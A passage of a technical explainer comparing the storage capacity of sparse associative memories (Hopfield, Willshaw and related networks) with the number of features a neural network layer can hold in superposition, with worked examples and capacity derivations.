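# Storage capacity of sparse associative memories and the number of features a neural network layer can hold

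## Patterns, features and the meanings of capacity

An associative memory is a network of simple units, or neurons, that restores a stored pattern from part of it or a damaged copy. All the patterns share one set of connections, so each pattern interferes with the recall of the others, and recall breaks down above a certain number of patterns. The layers of an artificial neural network have a similar limit. A layer turns its input into a list of numbers, its activation, which often represents more properties of the input than it has numbers. Researchers call this superposition. Properties in superposition interfere with one another much as patterns do, and in both systems the interference shrinks when only a few items are active at a time. Formulas of nearly the same form give the number of patterns a memory can store and the number of properties a layer can hold.

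### Restoring a pattern from a part of it

The physicist John Hopfield introduced the best-known model of associative memory in 1982. In *Modern Methods in Associative Memory*, Krotov, Hoover and colleagues (2025) compare recall in a Hopfield network to a ball rolling downhill. Each stored pattern lies at the bottom of a valley, an incomplete cue places the ball on the slope, and the ball comes to rest at the complete pattern. If the network stores too many patterns, the valley bottoms no longer coincide with them.

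A network of ten neurons is small enough to check by hand. A pattern assigns each neuron an activity, here on (1) or off (0). Pattern A switches on neurons 1, 2, 3 and 4, pattern B neurons 4, 5, 6 and 7, and pattern C neurons 1, 8, 9 and 10. The coding level f, the fraction of neurons active in a pattern, is 0.4. The Hebbian rule sets each connection to the sum, over patterns, of the product of the two neurons' activities, which here is the number of patterns in which both are on. No neuron connects to itself. During recall, each neuron adds up its connections from the neurons that are on and switches on if the total exceeds a threshold, here 1.5.

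Suppose the cue is neurons 1, 2 and 3, which is pattern A with one neuron missing. The table shows the total at each neuron, first with A, B and C stored, then with a fourth pattern, D (neurons 2, 3, 5 and 8), stored as well.

| Neuron | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C stored | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D stored as well | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

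With three patterns stored, the threshold switches on exactly neurons 1 to 4, which completes pattern A. Input from the pattern being recalled is the signal, and input from other patterns is crosstalk. Neurons 8, 9 and 10 each receive one unit of crosstalk because neuron 1 also belongs to pattern C. Storing pattern D adds enough crosstalk to make the recall fail. Neuron 8, which should stay off, now receives more input than neuron 1, which should be on, so any threshold that switches on neuron 1 also switches on neuron 8.

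For large networks, theorists draw the patterns at random and treat the crosstalk as noise. In Hopfield's version, with activities of +1 and −1, Krotov and colleagues calculate a signal of about N at each of the N neurons. The crosstalk from P patterns averages zero and has a typical size of √(PN). The ratio of signal to crosstalk is therefore √(N/P), which depends only on the load P/N, the number of stored patterns per neuron.

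### More directions than dimensions

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "this text is in French". The word has no settled definition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers defining a feature as any property that people can understand, but uses a broader definition, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. The paper treats each feature as a direction in the space of possible activations. The layer's activation is then the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by that feature's value.

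A layer of width m has room for at most m directions at right angles. If it carries n > m features, some of their directions must overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of three features in a plane, with their directions 120 degrees apart. Suppose only the first feature is active, with value 1. A reading along its own direction gives 1, and readings along the other two give −1/2 each, which is crosstalk. A threshold that sets negative readings to zero removes the crosstalk and recovers the features exactly. If two features are active with value 1, each reads 1/2, so the threshold picks out the right features but at half their values. If all three are active with value 1, their directions cancel, and the activation is the same as for an input with no features.

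The arrangement works as long as features seldom occur together. The activation probability p is the chance that a feature is nonzero on a given input, so on average k = pn of the n features are active. Elhage and colleagues point out that the number of nearly orthogonal directions can grow exponentially with the width, so high-dimensional spaces have far more room than the plane. That number does not measure capacity by itself because, as Shi and colleagues note, well-separated directions do not guarantee that the features can be recovered from a sum of those directions.

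### Two sums on shared units

An associative memory adds patterns into its connections, whereas a layer adds feature directions into its activation. In *A theory of sequence indexing and working memory in recurrent neural networks*, Frady, Kleyko and Sommer (2018) analysed a simple case of the second kind of addition. They summed M random vectors, one for each symbol in a sequence, on N neurons and then read the symbols back. The ratio of signal to crosstalk was √(N/M), the same as in a Hopfield network but with M counting vectors instead of patterns. If each position in the sequence holds a symbol only with probability p, pM replaces M in the formula, because empty positions add no crosstalk. They warn that the result becomes optimistic for extremely long sequences, where the vectors no longer behave as if they were independent.

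Sparsity refers to different things in the two systems. In a memory, most neurons are off in each pattern, whereas in a layer, few features are active at once, though each feature's direction may involve every neuron. Frady and colleagues found that making the random vectors themselves sparse did not change capacity until whole vectors became zero. The two systems can be matched by considering a single neuron of a memory. Under the Hebbian rule, its incoming connections are the sum of the patterns in which that neuron is on, about fP of the P patterns. These fP patterns are superimposed on N connections, just as pn active features are superimposed on m activation values. Patterns therefore correspond to features, neurons to dimensions, and coding level f to activation probability p.

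Do the two systems then obey the same law? For sparse patterns, Feng and Brunel (2021), in *Storage capacity of networks with discrete synapses and sparsely encoded memories*, give the largest load as

P/N ≈ 1 / (2f ln(1/f)).

For features, Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*, use

n/m = 1 / (p ln(1/p)).

The formula for n/m comes from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a sparse list of n numbers, k of them nonzero, from fewer than n measurements. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) summarises the theory as saying that a standard recovery method fails sharply when the number of measurements falls below roughly k ln(n/k). Setting k = pn and counting each of the m dimensions as one measurement gives the formula. At f = p = 0.01, the two expressions give about 11 patterns per neuron and 22 features per dimension.

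The two expressions are very similar, but both apply to the sparse limit. Sarkar and Deka give their function a value of one feature per dimension when every feature is always active, but the expression grows without bound there, so it is usable only for small p. Interpreting the factor of two also requires knowing what is being counted in each case.

### Four quantities called capacity

Shi and colleagues list seven quantities that go by the name of capacity in discussions of superposition alone. A comparison with memories needs four.

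The simplest meaning of capacity is the number of items per neuron or dimension at the point where recovery begins to fail. This is P/N for a memory and n/m for a layer. The formulas above give capacity in this sense.

Bits per connection measure information instead of items. The figure is the number of patterns times the information in each, divided by the number of connections. *Binary Willshaw learning yields high synaptic capacity for long-term familiarity memory* (2012) also reports a figure that divides by only the nonzero connections, on the grounds that silent ones take few resources to maintain or that the network could prune them. If half the connections are silent, this second figure is twice the first.

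Bits per activation value are the natural measure for a sum of vectors held in a layer, where the question is how much can be read back from the activation at a given moment. Estimates have risen as the analysis and the decoding improved. An early calculation, cited by Frady and colleagues, gave at least 0.16 bits per neuron, and *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks* (2017) found a maximum of about 0.5. Better decoders have reached 1.2 and then 1.4 bits, according to *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I* (2021). A single activation value with unlimited precision could encode any amount of information, so these figures are not limits on what numbers themselves can hold, and Shi and colleagues require a stated precision or noise level before counting messages. *Efficient Hyperdimensional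 Computing with Modular Composite Representations* (2025) accounts for precision by dividing by the number of bits used to store each value, as well as by the number of values.

For facts that a network keeps in its weights, such as the link between a country and its capital, the relevant measure of capacity is the number of items stored per parameter. In *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (2026), the largest number of associations P that an m × m weight matrix can store follows P ln P ~ m², so each association uses a number of weights proportional to ln P. Hopfield's network looks far worse by this measure, because a network of N units stores a number of patterns proportional to N in about N² connections, and the number of patterns per connection falls towards zero as the network grows. The number of bits per connection stays constant, because each pattern spans all N units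 and so holds more information in a larger network.

Each of these figures also depends on an error criterion. Hopfield's network holds about 0.138N random patterns if a small fraction of wrong neurons is acceptable. If recall must be free of error, the number drops to N/(2 ln N), the figure quoted for the standard model in *A Comparative Study of Sparse Associative Memories* (Gripon, Heusel and colleagues, 2015). For 10,000 neurons, these limits are about 1,380 and 540 patterns. In *Computational principles of biological memory*, Benna and Fusi (2015) use a looser test for memories that fade as new ones arrive. They count a memory as surviving while its signal exceeds the noise for an ideal observer who can inspect every connection. They acknowledge that real neural circuits may recover considerably less.

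For features, Shi and colleagues measure the share of a feature's variance that the readout explains. They place two features in one dimension, pointing in opposite directions, each equal to 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. A readout with a threshold at zero errs only when both are active, so it explains a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance. A purely linear readout explains at most half. At p = 0.05 the thresholded readout explains about 95 per cent, so the layer holds both features if the criterion allows 10 per cent of the variance to go unexplained, but not if it allows only 1 per cent.

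The strictest criterion for recall need not give the highest information. Frady and colleagues found that the total information read back from their networks peaks at a load where some symbols are recalled incorrectly. Between the limit of near-perfect recall and this peak, the extra symbols add more information than the errors remove.

### How much information a sparse pattern carries

To convert items into bits one needs the information in a single pattern. Let each neuron be on with probability f, independently of the others. Learning that a neuron is on yields log₂(1/f) bits, and this happens a fraction f of the time. Learning that it is off yields log₂(1/(1 − f)) bits, a fraction 1 − f of the time. The average is the entropy per neuron:

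H(f) = f log₂(1/f) + (1 − f) log₂(1/(1 − f)).

At f = 0.5 both terms equal one half and H is 1 bit. At f = 0.01 they are 0.066 and 0.014, so H is about 0.08 bits. As f becomes small, the "on" term accounts for most of H, which gives the common approximation H ≈ f log₂(1/f). At f = 0.01 this is about 18 per cent too low. *Competitive learning to generate sparse representations for associative memory* (2023) uses patterns that all have the same number of active neurons, so it counts the possible patterns and takes the logarithm. For 10 active neurons out of 1,000 this gives 78 bits per pattern, close to the 81 bits from the entropy formula.

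A pattern at f = 0.01 carries about a twelfth of the information of a pattern at f = 0.5, so a memory must hold more than twelve times as many patterns to store the same amount of information. P patterns of N·H(f) bits each, spread over N² connections, give (P/N)·H(f) bits per connection. In the sparse limit, P/N grows as 1/(2f ln(1/f)) while H shrinks as f log₂(1/f). The dependence on f cancels, and the product approaches 1/(2 ln 2), or about 0.72 bits per connection.

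Whether sparser patterns raise or lower the information stored per connection depends on how good the weights are. By Feng and Brunel's figures, a network with the best possible continuous weights stores two patterns per neuron at f = 0.5, or 2 bits per connection. As the patterns become sparser, the network can store more of them, but the information falls towards 0.72 bits per connection. The Hebbian rule stores only 0.14 bits per connection at f = 0.5. This rises slowly with sparsity, and at f = 0.01 the rule still stores about a third as many patterns as the best weights could. *The storage capacity of Potts models for semantic memory retrieval* reports a widespread but unproved belief that memories of this type store at most a fraction of a bit per connection. That is consistent with the Hebbian rule and with the sparse limit for the best weights, but it cannot hold for dense patterns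 with the best weights.

The same multiplication works for a layer if we consider only which features are present and ignore their values. Multiplying Sarkar and Deka's expression by p log₂(1/p) gives 1/ln 2, or about 1.44 bits, again regardless of the activation probability. Their expression gives the number of features per dimension, so this result is in bits per activation value, while the memory's 0.72 is in bits per connection.

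## The Willshaw network: on-off connections and sparse patterns

In the ten-neuron example, the strength of each connection is the number of patterns that use both its neurons. Willshaw, Buneman and Longuet-Higgins (1969), in *Non-Holographic Associative Memory*, proposed a network whose connections are either on or off. A connection switches on the first time a pattern uses both its neurons, and stays on. They wanted a simpler device with the advantages of a hologram, which can store many associations on a single plate.

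Suppose the small network stores patterns A, B, C and D in this way, with each neuron also connected to itself, and the cue is again neurons 1, 2 and 3. Neurons 1 to 4 each receive three inputs, one from every neuron in the cue, so the threshold can be 3. Neuron 5 receives two and stays off. Neuron 8 receives three and wrongly switches on, as it did when the connections stored counts. As long as the cue contains no wrong neurons, the only possible error is that a wrong neuron switches on, because every correct neuron reaches the threshold. A wrong neuron reaches it only if all its connections from the cue are on.

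### Counting the patterns that fit

The original network stores pairs of patterns, so that a pattern on one set of neurons recalls its partner on another. Each set has N neurons, with N² connections between the two sets, and each pattern has M active neurons at random positions. *Models of Distributed Associative Memory* (Willshaw, 1971) derives the network's capacity.

A given connection has a chance (M/N)² of being used by any one pair. After P pairs, the fraction of connections that are on is

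q = 1 − (1 − M²/N²)^P ≈ 1 − e^(−PM²/N²),

which rearranges to P = (N/M)² ln(1/(1 − q)).

During recall the threshold is M. An output neuron that should stay silent has M connections from the cue, and it fires wrongly if all of them are on, which has probability about q^M. Nearly all N output neurons should stay silent, so about N·q^M neurons fire wrongly per recall. Willshaw allows one such error per recall, so N·q^M = 1 and M = log₂ N / log₂(1/q).

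The remaining choice is q, and the best value is the one that stores the most information. Naming one active neuron out of N takes log₂ N bits, so each recalled pattern is worth about M log₂ N bits. Multiplying by P and dividing by the N² connections gives

bits per connection = ln(1/(1 − q)) × log₂(1/q).

This is 0.58 when a quarter or three quarters of the connections are on, and it peaks at ln 2, or 0.69, when half of them are. At that point M = log₂ N and

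P = ln 2 × (N/M)².

An on-off connection can hold at most one bit, so the network uses 69 per cent of what its connections could hold. Willshaw explains this by noting that when half the connections are on, most connections are either off or on because of a single pair. The average connection is used by 0.69 pairs. For random patterns, this means 50 per cent of connections are used by no pair, 35 per cent by one and 15 per cent by more than one. A count would differ from an on-off value only for that last 15 per cent.

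### A network of 1,000 neurons

For N = 1,000, log₂ N is about 10. With ten active neurons per pattern, the network holds 0.693 × (1,000/10)², or about 6,900 pairs. The ten connections from the cue to a neuron that should be silent are all on with probability 1/1,024. There are 990 such neurons, so each recall adds about one wrong neuron to the ten right ones. The table applies the same formulas to other loads.

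| Active neurons M | Pairs stored P | Fraction of connections on | Wrong neurons per recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6,931 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 10 | 13,863 | 0.75 | 56 |
| 20 | 6,931 | 0.94 | 270 |
| 20 | 1,733 | 0.50 | 0.001 |

Doubling the number of pairs makes 56 wrong neurons fire along with the ten right ones. Doubling M does more damage, because each pair then turns on four times as many connections. If the number of pairs also falls to a quarter, half the connections are on again, and the larger patterns reduce errors because a neuron that should stay silent now fires only if 20 connections are all on by chance.

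These figures treat the connections to a neuron as independent, but a neuron that belongs to more patterns than average has more of its connections on. Real error rates are therefore somewhat higher, and can be several times higher where errors are rare.

Recognising a pattern as familiar is much easier than recalling it. In a network that associates patterns with themselves, a random set of ten neurons looks familiar only if all 45 connections among them are on. With 6,900 patterns stored, the chance is below one in a trillion. With 13,900 it is still only a few in a million, although recall has already failed. Gripon and colleagues proved that for patterns with ln N active neurons, false recognition of a random pattern becomes near-certain only above 2(N/ln N)² ln(ln N) stored patterns.

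To keep learning without overload, the network has to forget old pairs. Willshaw and Longuet-Higgins considered switching off a few connections at random whenever a new pair arrives, so that the fraction of connections switched on stays constant. The trace of an old pair then fades exponentially, over roughly as many new pairs as the network effectively holds. Recalling a partly faded pair requires a threshold lower than M, which reduces the number of pairs the network can hold.

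### Bits per connection in finite networks

The capacity of ln 2 bits per connection applies to infinitely large networks. At N = 1,000, a pattern with ten active neurons carries 78 bits, not the 100 given by M log₂ N, so storing 6,931 such patterns gives 0.54 bits per connection. Telling the wrong neuron from the right ones also takes information. After subtracting this, Willshaw found that a network of 1,024 neurons reaches 76 per cent of ln 2, or about 0.53 bits per connection. With about a million neurons, this rises only to 0.58 bits.

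Allowing more errors raises the information per connection further. If the cues have about seven active neurons instead of ten, the same network of 1,024 neurons stores more pairs, and each recall contains about as many wrong neurons as right ones. The network then stores 0.64 bits per connection. Willshaw concluded that the network stores the most information when it holds many pairs and recalls each of them poorly, which agrees with what Frady and colleagues found for sums of vectors. Palm (1980), in *On associative memory*, calculated more than 6,500 bits for a 100 × 100 matrix of one-bit elements (0.65 bits per element) and more than 688,000 for a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix (0.69 bits per element). By Willshaw's formulas, networks of these sizes get that close to ln 2 only if recall produces more wrong neurons than right ones, so Palm's figures are poor guides to the capacity for accurate recall.

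In *On the Information Storage Capacity of Local Learning Rules*, Palm (1992) showed that a network with a local learning rule has twice the capacity when it stores pairs of patterns, recalling one from the other, as when it restores each pattern from part of itself. The Willshaw network's capacity for pairs is ln 2 bits per connection, so its capacity for restoring patterns is about 0.35 bits per connection. The factor of two is plausible because, when patterns are associated with themselves, neuron i connects to neuron j whenever j connects to i, so half of the N² entries in the connection matrix repeat the other half.

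A single step of completion recovers even less information. Suppose the cue contains half of a pattern's active neurons and no wrong ones. To keep errors at one per recall, the cue must contain log₂ N neurons, so M doubles to 2 log₂ N. Recall then supplies the M/2 missing neurons, each worth about log₂ N = M/2 bits, for a total of M²/4 bits per pattern. With ln 2 × (N/M)² patterns, the total is (ln 2)/4 × N² bits, or 0.17 bits for each of the N² entries. Cues containing more or less than half of the pattern yield fewer bits per entry.

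Damage to the connections reduces capacity more than an incomplete cue does. Willshaw and Longuet-Higgins calculated that an intact network of a million neurons on each side holds 1.7 billion pairs with 20 active neurons per pattern. If half of the connections that should be on have failed, reliable recall needs 84 active neurons per pattern, and the number of pairs drops to 39 million. They first assumed that missing neurons in the cue had the same effect, but Willshaw corrected this in his thesis. Damage removes a different number of inputs from each correct neuron, so the threshold needs a safety margin. An incomplete cue removes the same number from all of them, so the threshold can equal the number of active neurons in the cue. By the formulas above, a network with half of every cue missing needs M = 40 and holds about 430 million pairs, eleven times as many as the damaged network.

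### The price of less sparse patterns

The Willshaw capacity resembles the sparse-pattern law of the previous section. With M = log₂ N and coding level f = M/N, the load becomes

P/N = (ln 2)² / (f ln N).

In a very large network, ln N and ln(1/f) are nearly equal, so the load approaches 0.48/(f ln(1/f)). The best graded weights have 0.50 in place of 0.48, so on-off connections lose only about 4 per cent of the capacity in this limit. The load approaches the limit slowly, however. At N = 1,000 and f = 0.01, the network holds 6.9 pairs per neuron, while the formula for the best weights gives 11.

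The agreement holds only if patterns become sparser as the network grows. Suppose instead that f stays at 0.01 while N rises to a million, so that each pattern has 10,000 active neurons. Each pair uses a hundred million connections, and errors reach one wrong neuron per recall when 99.9 per cent of the connections are on. With nearly all of them on, each on-off connection carries very little information, and the network holds fewer than 70,000 pairs, compared with 1.7 billion when M = 20. The best graded weights would still store about 11 patterns per neuron, or 11 million.

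### Counts, blocks and other sparse codes

Gripon and colleagues compared the Willshaw network with two other memories for patterns with about ln N active neurons. The first, by the neuroscientist Shun-ichi Amari, counts how many patterns use each connection. The second, by Gripon and Claude Berrou, divides the neurons into blocks, and each pattern has exactly one active neuron per block. All three store a number of patterns proportional to (N/ln N)².

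For the Willshaw network with M = ln N, the exact constant c in P = c(N/M)² is −ln(1 − 1/e), or about 0.46. Below this value, the probability that a given stored pattern survives a recall step without error tends to 1, and above it the probability of an error tends to 1. The rough derivation gives the same constant, because the condition N·q^M = 1 means q = 1/e when M = ln N. Requiring recall without error therefore does not reduce the number of patterns in the large-network limit, whereas in Hopfield's network it reduces the number by a factor that grows with ln N. If the cue lacks half its active neurons, the constant falls to about 0.15.

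The guarantee is for one given pattern. Löwe and Vermet (2026), in *On Associative Neural Networks for Sparse Patterns with Large Capacities*, distinguish it from the stronger requirement that all patterns be stable at once. A rough estimate suggests that this requirement reduces the number of patterns the network can store to about a ninth. About N² patterns must be stable instead of one, so the expected number of errors per recall must be smaller by a factor of about N², which requires M to be about three times as large. Löwe and Vermet also study versions in which one connection joins r neurons, where the number of patterns grows as (N/ln N)^r.

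The proven bounds are too loose to separate the three memories well. For Amari's network, the proofs establish stability up to a constant of 0.135 and failure above 0.46. Gripon and colleagues therefore ran simulations with 2,048 neurons and eight active neurons per pattern, four of which were missing from the cue. The block network made the fewest errors and Amari's the most, whether recall used a fixed threshold, an adjustable one or an exhaustive search for matching patterns. Keeping counts did not improve performance, as one would expect if few connections serve more than one pattern.

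Restricting a pattern to one active neuron per block reduces both the information it carries and the number of connections needed by about 12 per cent. With eight blocks of 256 neurons, a pattern carries 64 bits, compared with about 73 bits for eight active neurons anywhere among 2,048. The block network needs no connections within a block, so it has about 1.84 million connections instead of 2.10 million. The information per pattern per connection is therefore almost unchanged. Block codes help because they limit where errors can occur. If the cue supplies the active neuron in four blocks, errors can occur only in the other four, where the network selects the best-supported neuron in each block. This halves the number of candidates for error but does not change how capacity grows with N.

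The blocks also make repeated recall steps more reliable. In the Willshaw network, a fixed threshold always leads to a stable state but gives more errors than an adjustable one. An adjustable threshold can make the network alternate forever between two states, and Gripon and colleagues give an example with only five neurons. The block network avoids both problems with a rule that counts at most one input from each block. Recall starts with every neuron on in the blocks that the cue leaves empty, and each step can only switch neurons off, so the network must reach a stable state.

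Signed neurons can do slightly better. Heusel and Löwe analysed a network whose neurons take the values −1, 0 and +1, again with about ln N of them nonzero in each pattern (*The Sparse Blume-Emery-Griffiths Model of Associative Memories*, 2017). Their formula allows a constant of up to about 0.51, compared with 0.46 for the Willshaw network, and the sign of each active neuron carries an extra bit. The comparison is uneven, because their network uses two graded weights for each pair of neurons.

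All these results assume random patterns in which every neuron is equally likely to be active, which is seldom true of real data. In images of handwritten digits, for instance, some pixels are on far more often than others. *Competitive learning to generate sparse representations for associative memory* uses an encoder to produce more suitable patterns. The encoder has several groups of neurons, each assigned a random patch of the image, and only the best-matching neuron in each group becomes active, which gives a block code. A penalty on neurons that are selected too often evens out their use. In tests on images of digits and clothing, the memory performed almost as well with these codes as with random patterns.

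## Hopfield networks with dense and with sparse patterns

The Willshaw network holds many patterns only because each pattern uses few neurons. Hopfield's network of 1982 starts from the other extreme, with patterns in which half the neurons are active. Each neuron has activity +1 or −1, and the Hebbian rule sets the connection between neurons i and j to

Jᵢⱼ = (1/N) Σ_μ ξᵢ(μ) ξⱼ(μ),

where ξᵢ(μ) is the activity of neuron i in pattern μ and the sum runs over all P patterns. Two neurons that agree in most patterns get a positive connection, and two that mostly disagree get a negative one. No neuron connects to itself. During recall, each neuron in turn computes its input hᵢ = Σ_j Jᵢⱼxⱼ from the current activities x and takes the sign of the result.

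*Sparse Representations, Inference and Learning* (2023) gives this rule together with Hopfield's energy function,

E = −½ Σ Jᵢⱼ xᵢ xⱼ,

with the sum over all i and j. The energy is the height of the landscape in which recall rolls downhill. If neuron i changes sign, the energy changes by 2xᵢhᵢ, where xᵢ is its old activity. A neuron changes only when its input has the opposite sign to its activity, so this quantity is negative and every change lowers the energy. The network has a finite number of states, so it must eventually stop. The argument requires connections that are equal in both directions and neurons that update one at a time.

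With the Hebbian connections, up to a constant, the energy is −1/(2N) times the sum of the squared overlaps between the network's state and each stored pattern. A state that closely matches one pattern therefore has low energy. Reversing every sign in a state leaves its energy unchanged, so storing a pattern also stores its sign-reversed copy.

### Signal and crosstalk with half the neurons active

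Suppose the network is exactly in pattern 1. The input to neuron i then splits into two parts:

hᵢ ≈ ξᵢ(1) + (1/N) Σ_{μ≠1} Σ_j ξᵢ(μ) ξⱼ(μ) ξⱼ(1).

The first part is the signal, which has size 1 and the correct sign. The second is crosstalk, a sum of about PN random signs divided by N, so its mean is zero and its variance is P/N. The neuron takes the wrong sign if the crosstalk opposes the signal and exceeds 1 in size, which is √(N/P) standard deviations. At low loads this happens with probability roughly e^(−N/(2P)).

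For a given pattern to be free of errors, the expected number of wrong neurons, N·e^(−N/(2P)), must stay below 1. This limits P to N/(2 ln N). For all the patterns to be free of errors, none of the NP neuron values may be wrong, so NP·e^(−N/(2P)) must stay below 1. Since P is nearly proportional to N, ln(NP) is about 2 ln N, and the limit halves to N/(4 ln N). Robert McEliece and others established both figures in 1987. In 1985 and 1987, Daniel Amit, Hanoch Gutfreund and Haim Sompolinsky calculated the larger limit of 0.138N, which allows a small fraction of wrong neurons in every pattern.

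The table applies these criteria to a network of 10,000 neurons. The error columns show how many neurons would change sign if the network started in the exact pattern and every neuron updated once.

| Criterion | Formula | Patterns | Wrong neurons per pattern | Wrong neurons in all patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small fraction of errors | 0.138N | 1,380 | 36 | 49,000 |
| One given pattern free of errors | N/(2 ln N) | 543 | 0.09 | 48 |
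| All patterns free of errors | N/(4 ln N) | 271 | 0.000006 | 0.002 |

With 543 patterns stored, about 91 per cent are perfectly stable and most of the others have one wrong neuron. Halving the number of patterns makes an error anywhere in the memory unlikely. Lucibello and Mézard (2023), in *The Exponential Capacity of Dense Associative Memories*, state that in Hopfield's network the limit for recalling one pattern is the same as the limit for recalling all of them. This is true if a fraction of errors is allowed, because in a large network that fraction is almost the same for every pattern. For error-free recall, the limit for one pattern is twice the limit for all patterns.

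A damaged cue lowers the limits further if the network must repair it in one step. If a fraction ρ of the cue's neurons have the wrong sign, the signal shrinks to 1 − 2ρ of its original size while the crosstalk stays the same, so the number of patterns is multiplied by (1 − 2ρ)². With a tenth of the cue wrong, the limit drops from 543 patterns to about 350. Repeated steps can do better, because each step that removes errors strengthens the signal for the next.

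### Where 0.138 comes from

The one-step calculation cannot explain why recall breaks down at a load of 0.138. It predicts that 0.36 per cent of neurons go wrong at that load and 1.3 per cent at a load of 0.2, with no sudden change in between. Recall breaks down because errors feed back. Each wrong neuron weakens the signal to all the others. Crosstalk also biases the errors so that they move the network's state towards the other patterns, which strengthens those patterns' influence.

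Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky accounted for this feedback with the replica method, a technique from the physics of disordered magnets for averaging over all random choices of patterns. Stojnic (2024), in *Capacity of the Hebbian-Hopfield network associative memory*, reached the same value by a different method and wrote it as an explicit formula. Let δ be the fraction of wrong neurons in the recalled state, and let y be the number for which the error function erf(y) equals 1 − 2δ. The capacity is the largest value, over all δ, of

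P/N = [ (1 − 2δ)/(√2·y) − √(2/π)·e^(−y²) ]².

The maximum of P/N is 0.1379, at δ of about 1.6 per cent. The signal is then 1 − 2δ = 0.968. An error rate of 1.6 per cent corresponds to a signal 2.14 times the crosstalk, so the crosstalk must be 0.452, which is the first term in the brackets. Feedback contributes 0.081 of this, which is the second term, and the remaining 0.371 is √(P/N), the crosstalk in the one-step calculation. When P/N is above the maximum, no error rate satisfies the equation, so the network has no stable state close to the pattern.

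For 10,000 neurons, 1.6 per cent is about 160 wrong neurons, more than four times the 36 that go wrong in the first step. *Efficiency of Local Learning Rules in Threshold-Linear Associative Networks* (Schönsberg, Roudi and Treves, 2020) reports a similar error rate of about 1.5 per cent just below capacity and a jump to 50 per cent, the level of chance, just above it.

The replica calculation is not a rigorous proof, and its simplest version assumes a symmetry that the true solution lacks. *Capacity of the Hopfield-Hebbian dynamics with correlated patterns* (Stojnic, 2026) surveys attempts to check the calculation. Dropping the symmetry assumption raises the estimated capacity only from 0.1379 to 0.1382. Mathematicians have proved that the capacity is at least 0.113. A stricter criterion requires an energy barrier around each pattern, meaning that every state at some distance from the pattern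 has a higher energy than the pattern. Stojnic estimates the capacity under this criterion to be 0.130.

If each connection keeps only the sign of its Hebbian value, the capacity falls by less than a third, from 0.14 to 0.10, as Feng and Brunel report from earlier work by Sompolinsky. If most connections are instead removed at random, leaving very few, the network can store up to 2/π, or about 0.64, patterns per connection that each neuron receives, according to Schönsberg and colleagues. The connection from i to j is then effectively independent of the one from j to i, which removes the harmful feedback. As the load rises, the recalled pattern deteriorates smoothly, and at the limit it no longer resembles the stored one.

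### Why the plain rule fails for sparse patterns

A network with Hopfield's rule stores fewer sparse patterns than dense ones, even though each sparse pattern carries less information. At a coding level of f = 0.01, two random patterns agree on 98 per cent of neurons because most neurons are off in both. When the network recalls a pattern, a neuron that should be on therefore receives an input of +1 from that pattern and about −0.96 from every other stored pattern in which it is off. Two such patterns outweigh the signal, so with only three patterns stored, nearly every neuron that should be on switches off, and the network settles into a state with almost no activity.

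The obvious fix is to subtract the mean activity from each value before multiplying. *Local learning rules to attenuate forgetting in neural networks* (2018) explains that the encoded patterns then have a mean of zero, so two unrelated patterns no longer overlap on average. This is called the covariance rule because each connection becomes proportional to the covariance of the two neurons' activities.

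Subtracting the mean is not enough if neurons still switch at zero input. At f = 0.01 the mean activity is −0.98, so after subtraction an active neuron has a value of +1.98 and a silent one −0.02. Their inputs are proportional to these values, so a threshold at zero is 99 times closer to the input of silent neurons than to that of active ones, and slight crosstalk switches silent neurons on. Gripon and colleagues cite a lower bound on the capacity of this network that is proportional to f²(1 − f)²N/ln N. The bound falls by a factor of about 640 when f drops from 0.5 to 0.01.

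The network needs a threshold between the two input levels. Mikhail Tsodyks and Mikhail Feigelman combined such a threshold with the covariance rule in 1988, using activities of 0 and 1. Amari analysed sparse patterns in 1989. *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity* (2024) likewise concludes that a Hopfield network can benefit from sparsity only if both its learning rule and its recall procedure change.

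With activities of 0 and 1, a network can sometimes do without subtracting the mean. In Amari's network, the strength of each connection is the number of patterns in which both its neurons are active. A neuron is active in about fP patterns, and each of them shares about f²N active neurons with the pattern being recalled. A threshold can cancel the average crosstalk, but some neurons belong to more patterns than others, which adds a variance of fP·(f²N)². Chance variation in the overlaps adds a variance of fP·f²N, whether or not the mean is subtracted. The first variance is f²N times the second.

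In the simulations by Gripon and colleagues, eight of 2,048 neurons are active, so f²N is only 0.03 and counting works well without subtraction. With f = 0.01 and a million neurons, f²N is 100. Uneven use then makes the crosstalk variance about a hundred times larger, and the network holds only about a hundredth as many patterns. The covariance rule avoids this loss because each pattern contributes only its overlap minus the overlap expected by chance.

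### Deriving the sparse law

Let ηᵢ(μ) be the activity, 0 or 1, of neuron i in pattern μ. Feng and Brunel write the rule of Tsodyks and Feigelman as

Wᵢⱼ = 1/(N f(1 − f)) · Σ_μ (ηᵢ(μ) − f)(ηⱼ(μ) − f).

When the network is in pattern 1, that pattern contributes ηᵢ(1) − f to the input of neuron i. The contribution is 1 − f if the neuron should be active and −f if it should be silent, a difference of 1 at any coding level f.

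The crosstalk comes from about P other patterns. In each of them, the values η − f have a variance of f(1 − f) at neuron i and at each of the fN active neurons that send it input. Multiplying these together and dividing by the square of the scaling factor gives

crosstalk variance = P · f(1 − f) · fN · f(1 − f) / (N f(1 − f))² = fP/N.

The crosstalk therefore depends on fP/N, whereas in Hopfield's network it depends on P/N. Having fewer active neurons reduces the crosstalk without changing the size of the gap.

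For small f, silent neurons have an input near 0 and active ones near 1. Put the threshold at θ, somewhere between them. A silent neuron switches on wrongly if its crosstalk exceeds θ, which has a probability of roughly e^(−θ²N/(2fP)). There are nearly N silent neurons but only fN active ones, so the false activations stay fewer than the true ones only if this probability is below f. Taking logarithms gives

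P/N < θ² / (2f ln(1/f)).

The highest capacity comes from the highest usable threshold. As f approaches zero, the crosstalk at capacity also approaches zero, so the threshold can move up to 1 without silencing the active neurons. The result is

P/N ≈ 1/(2f ln(1/f)),

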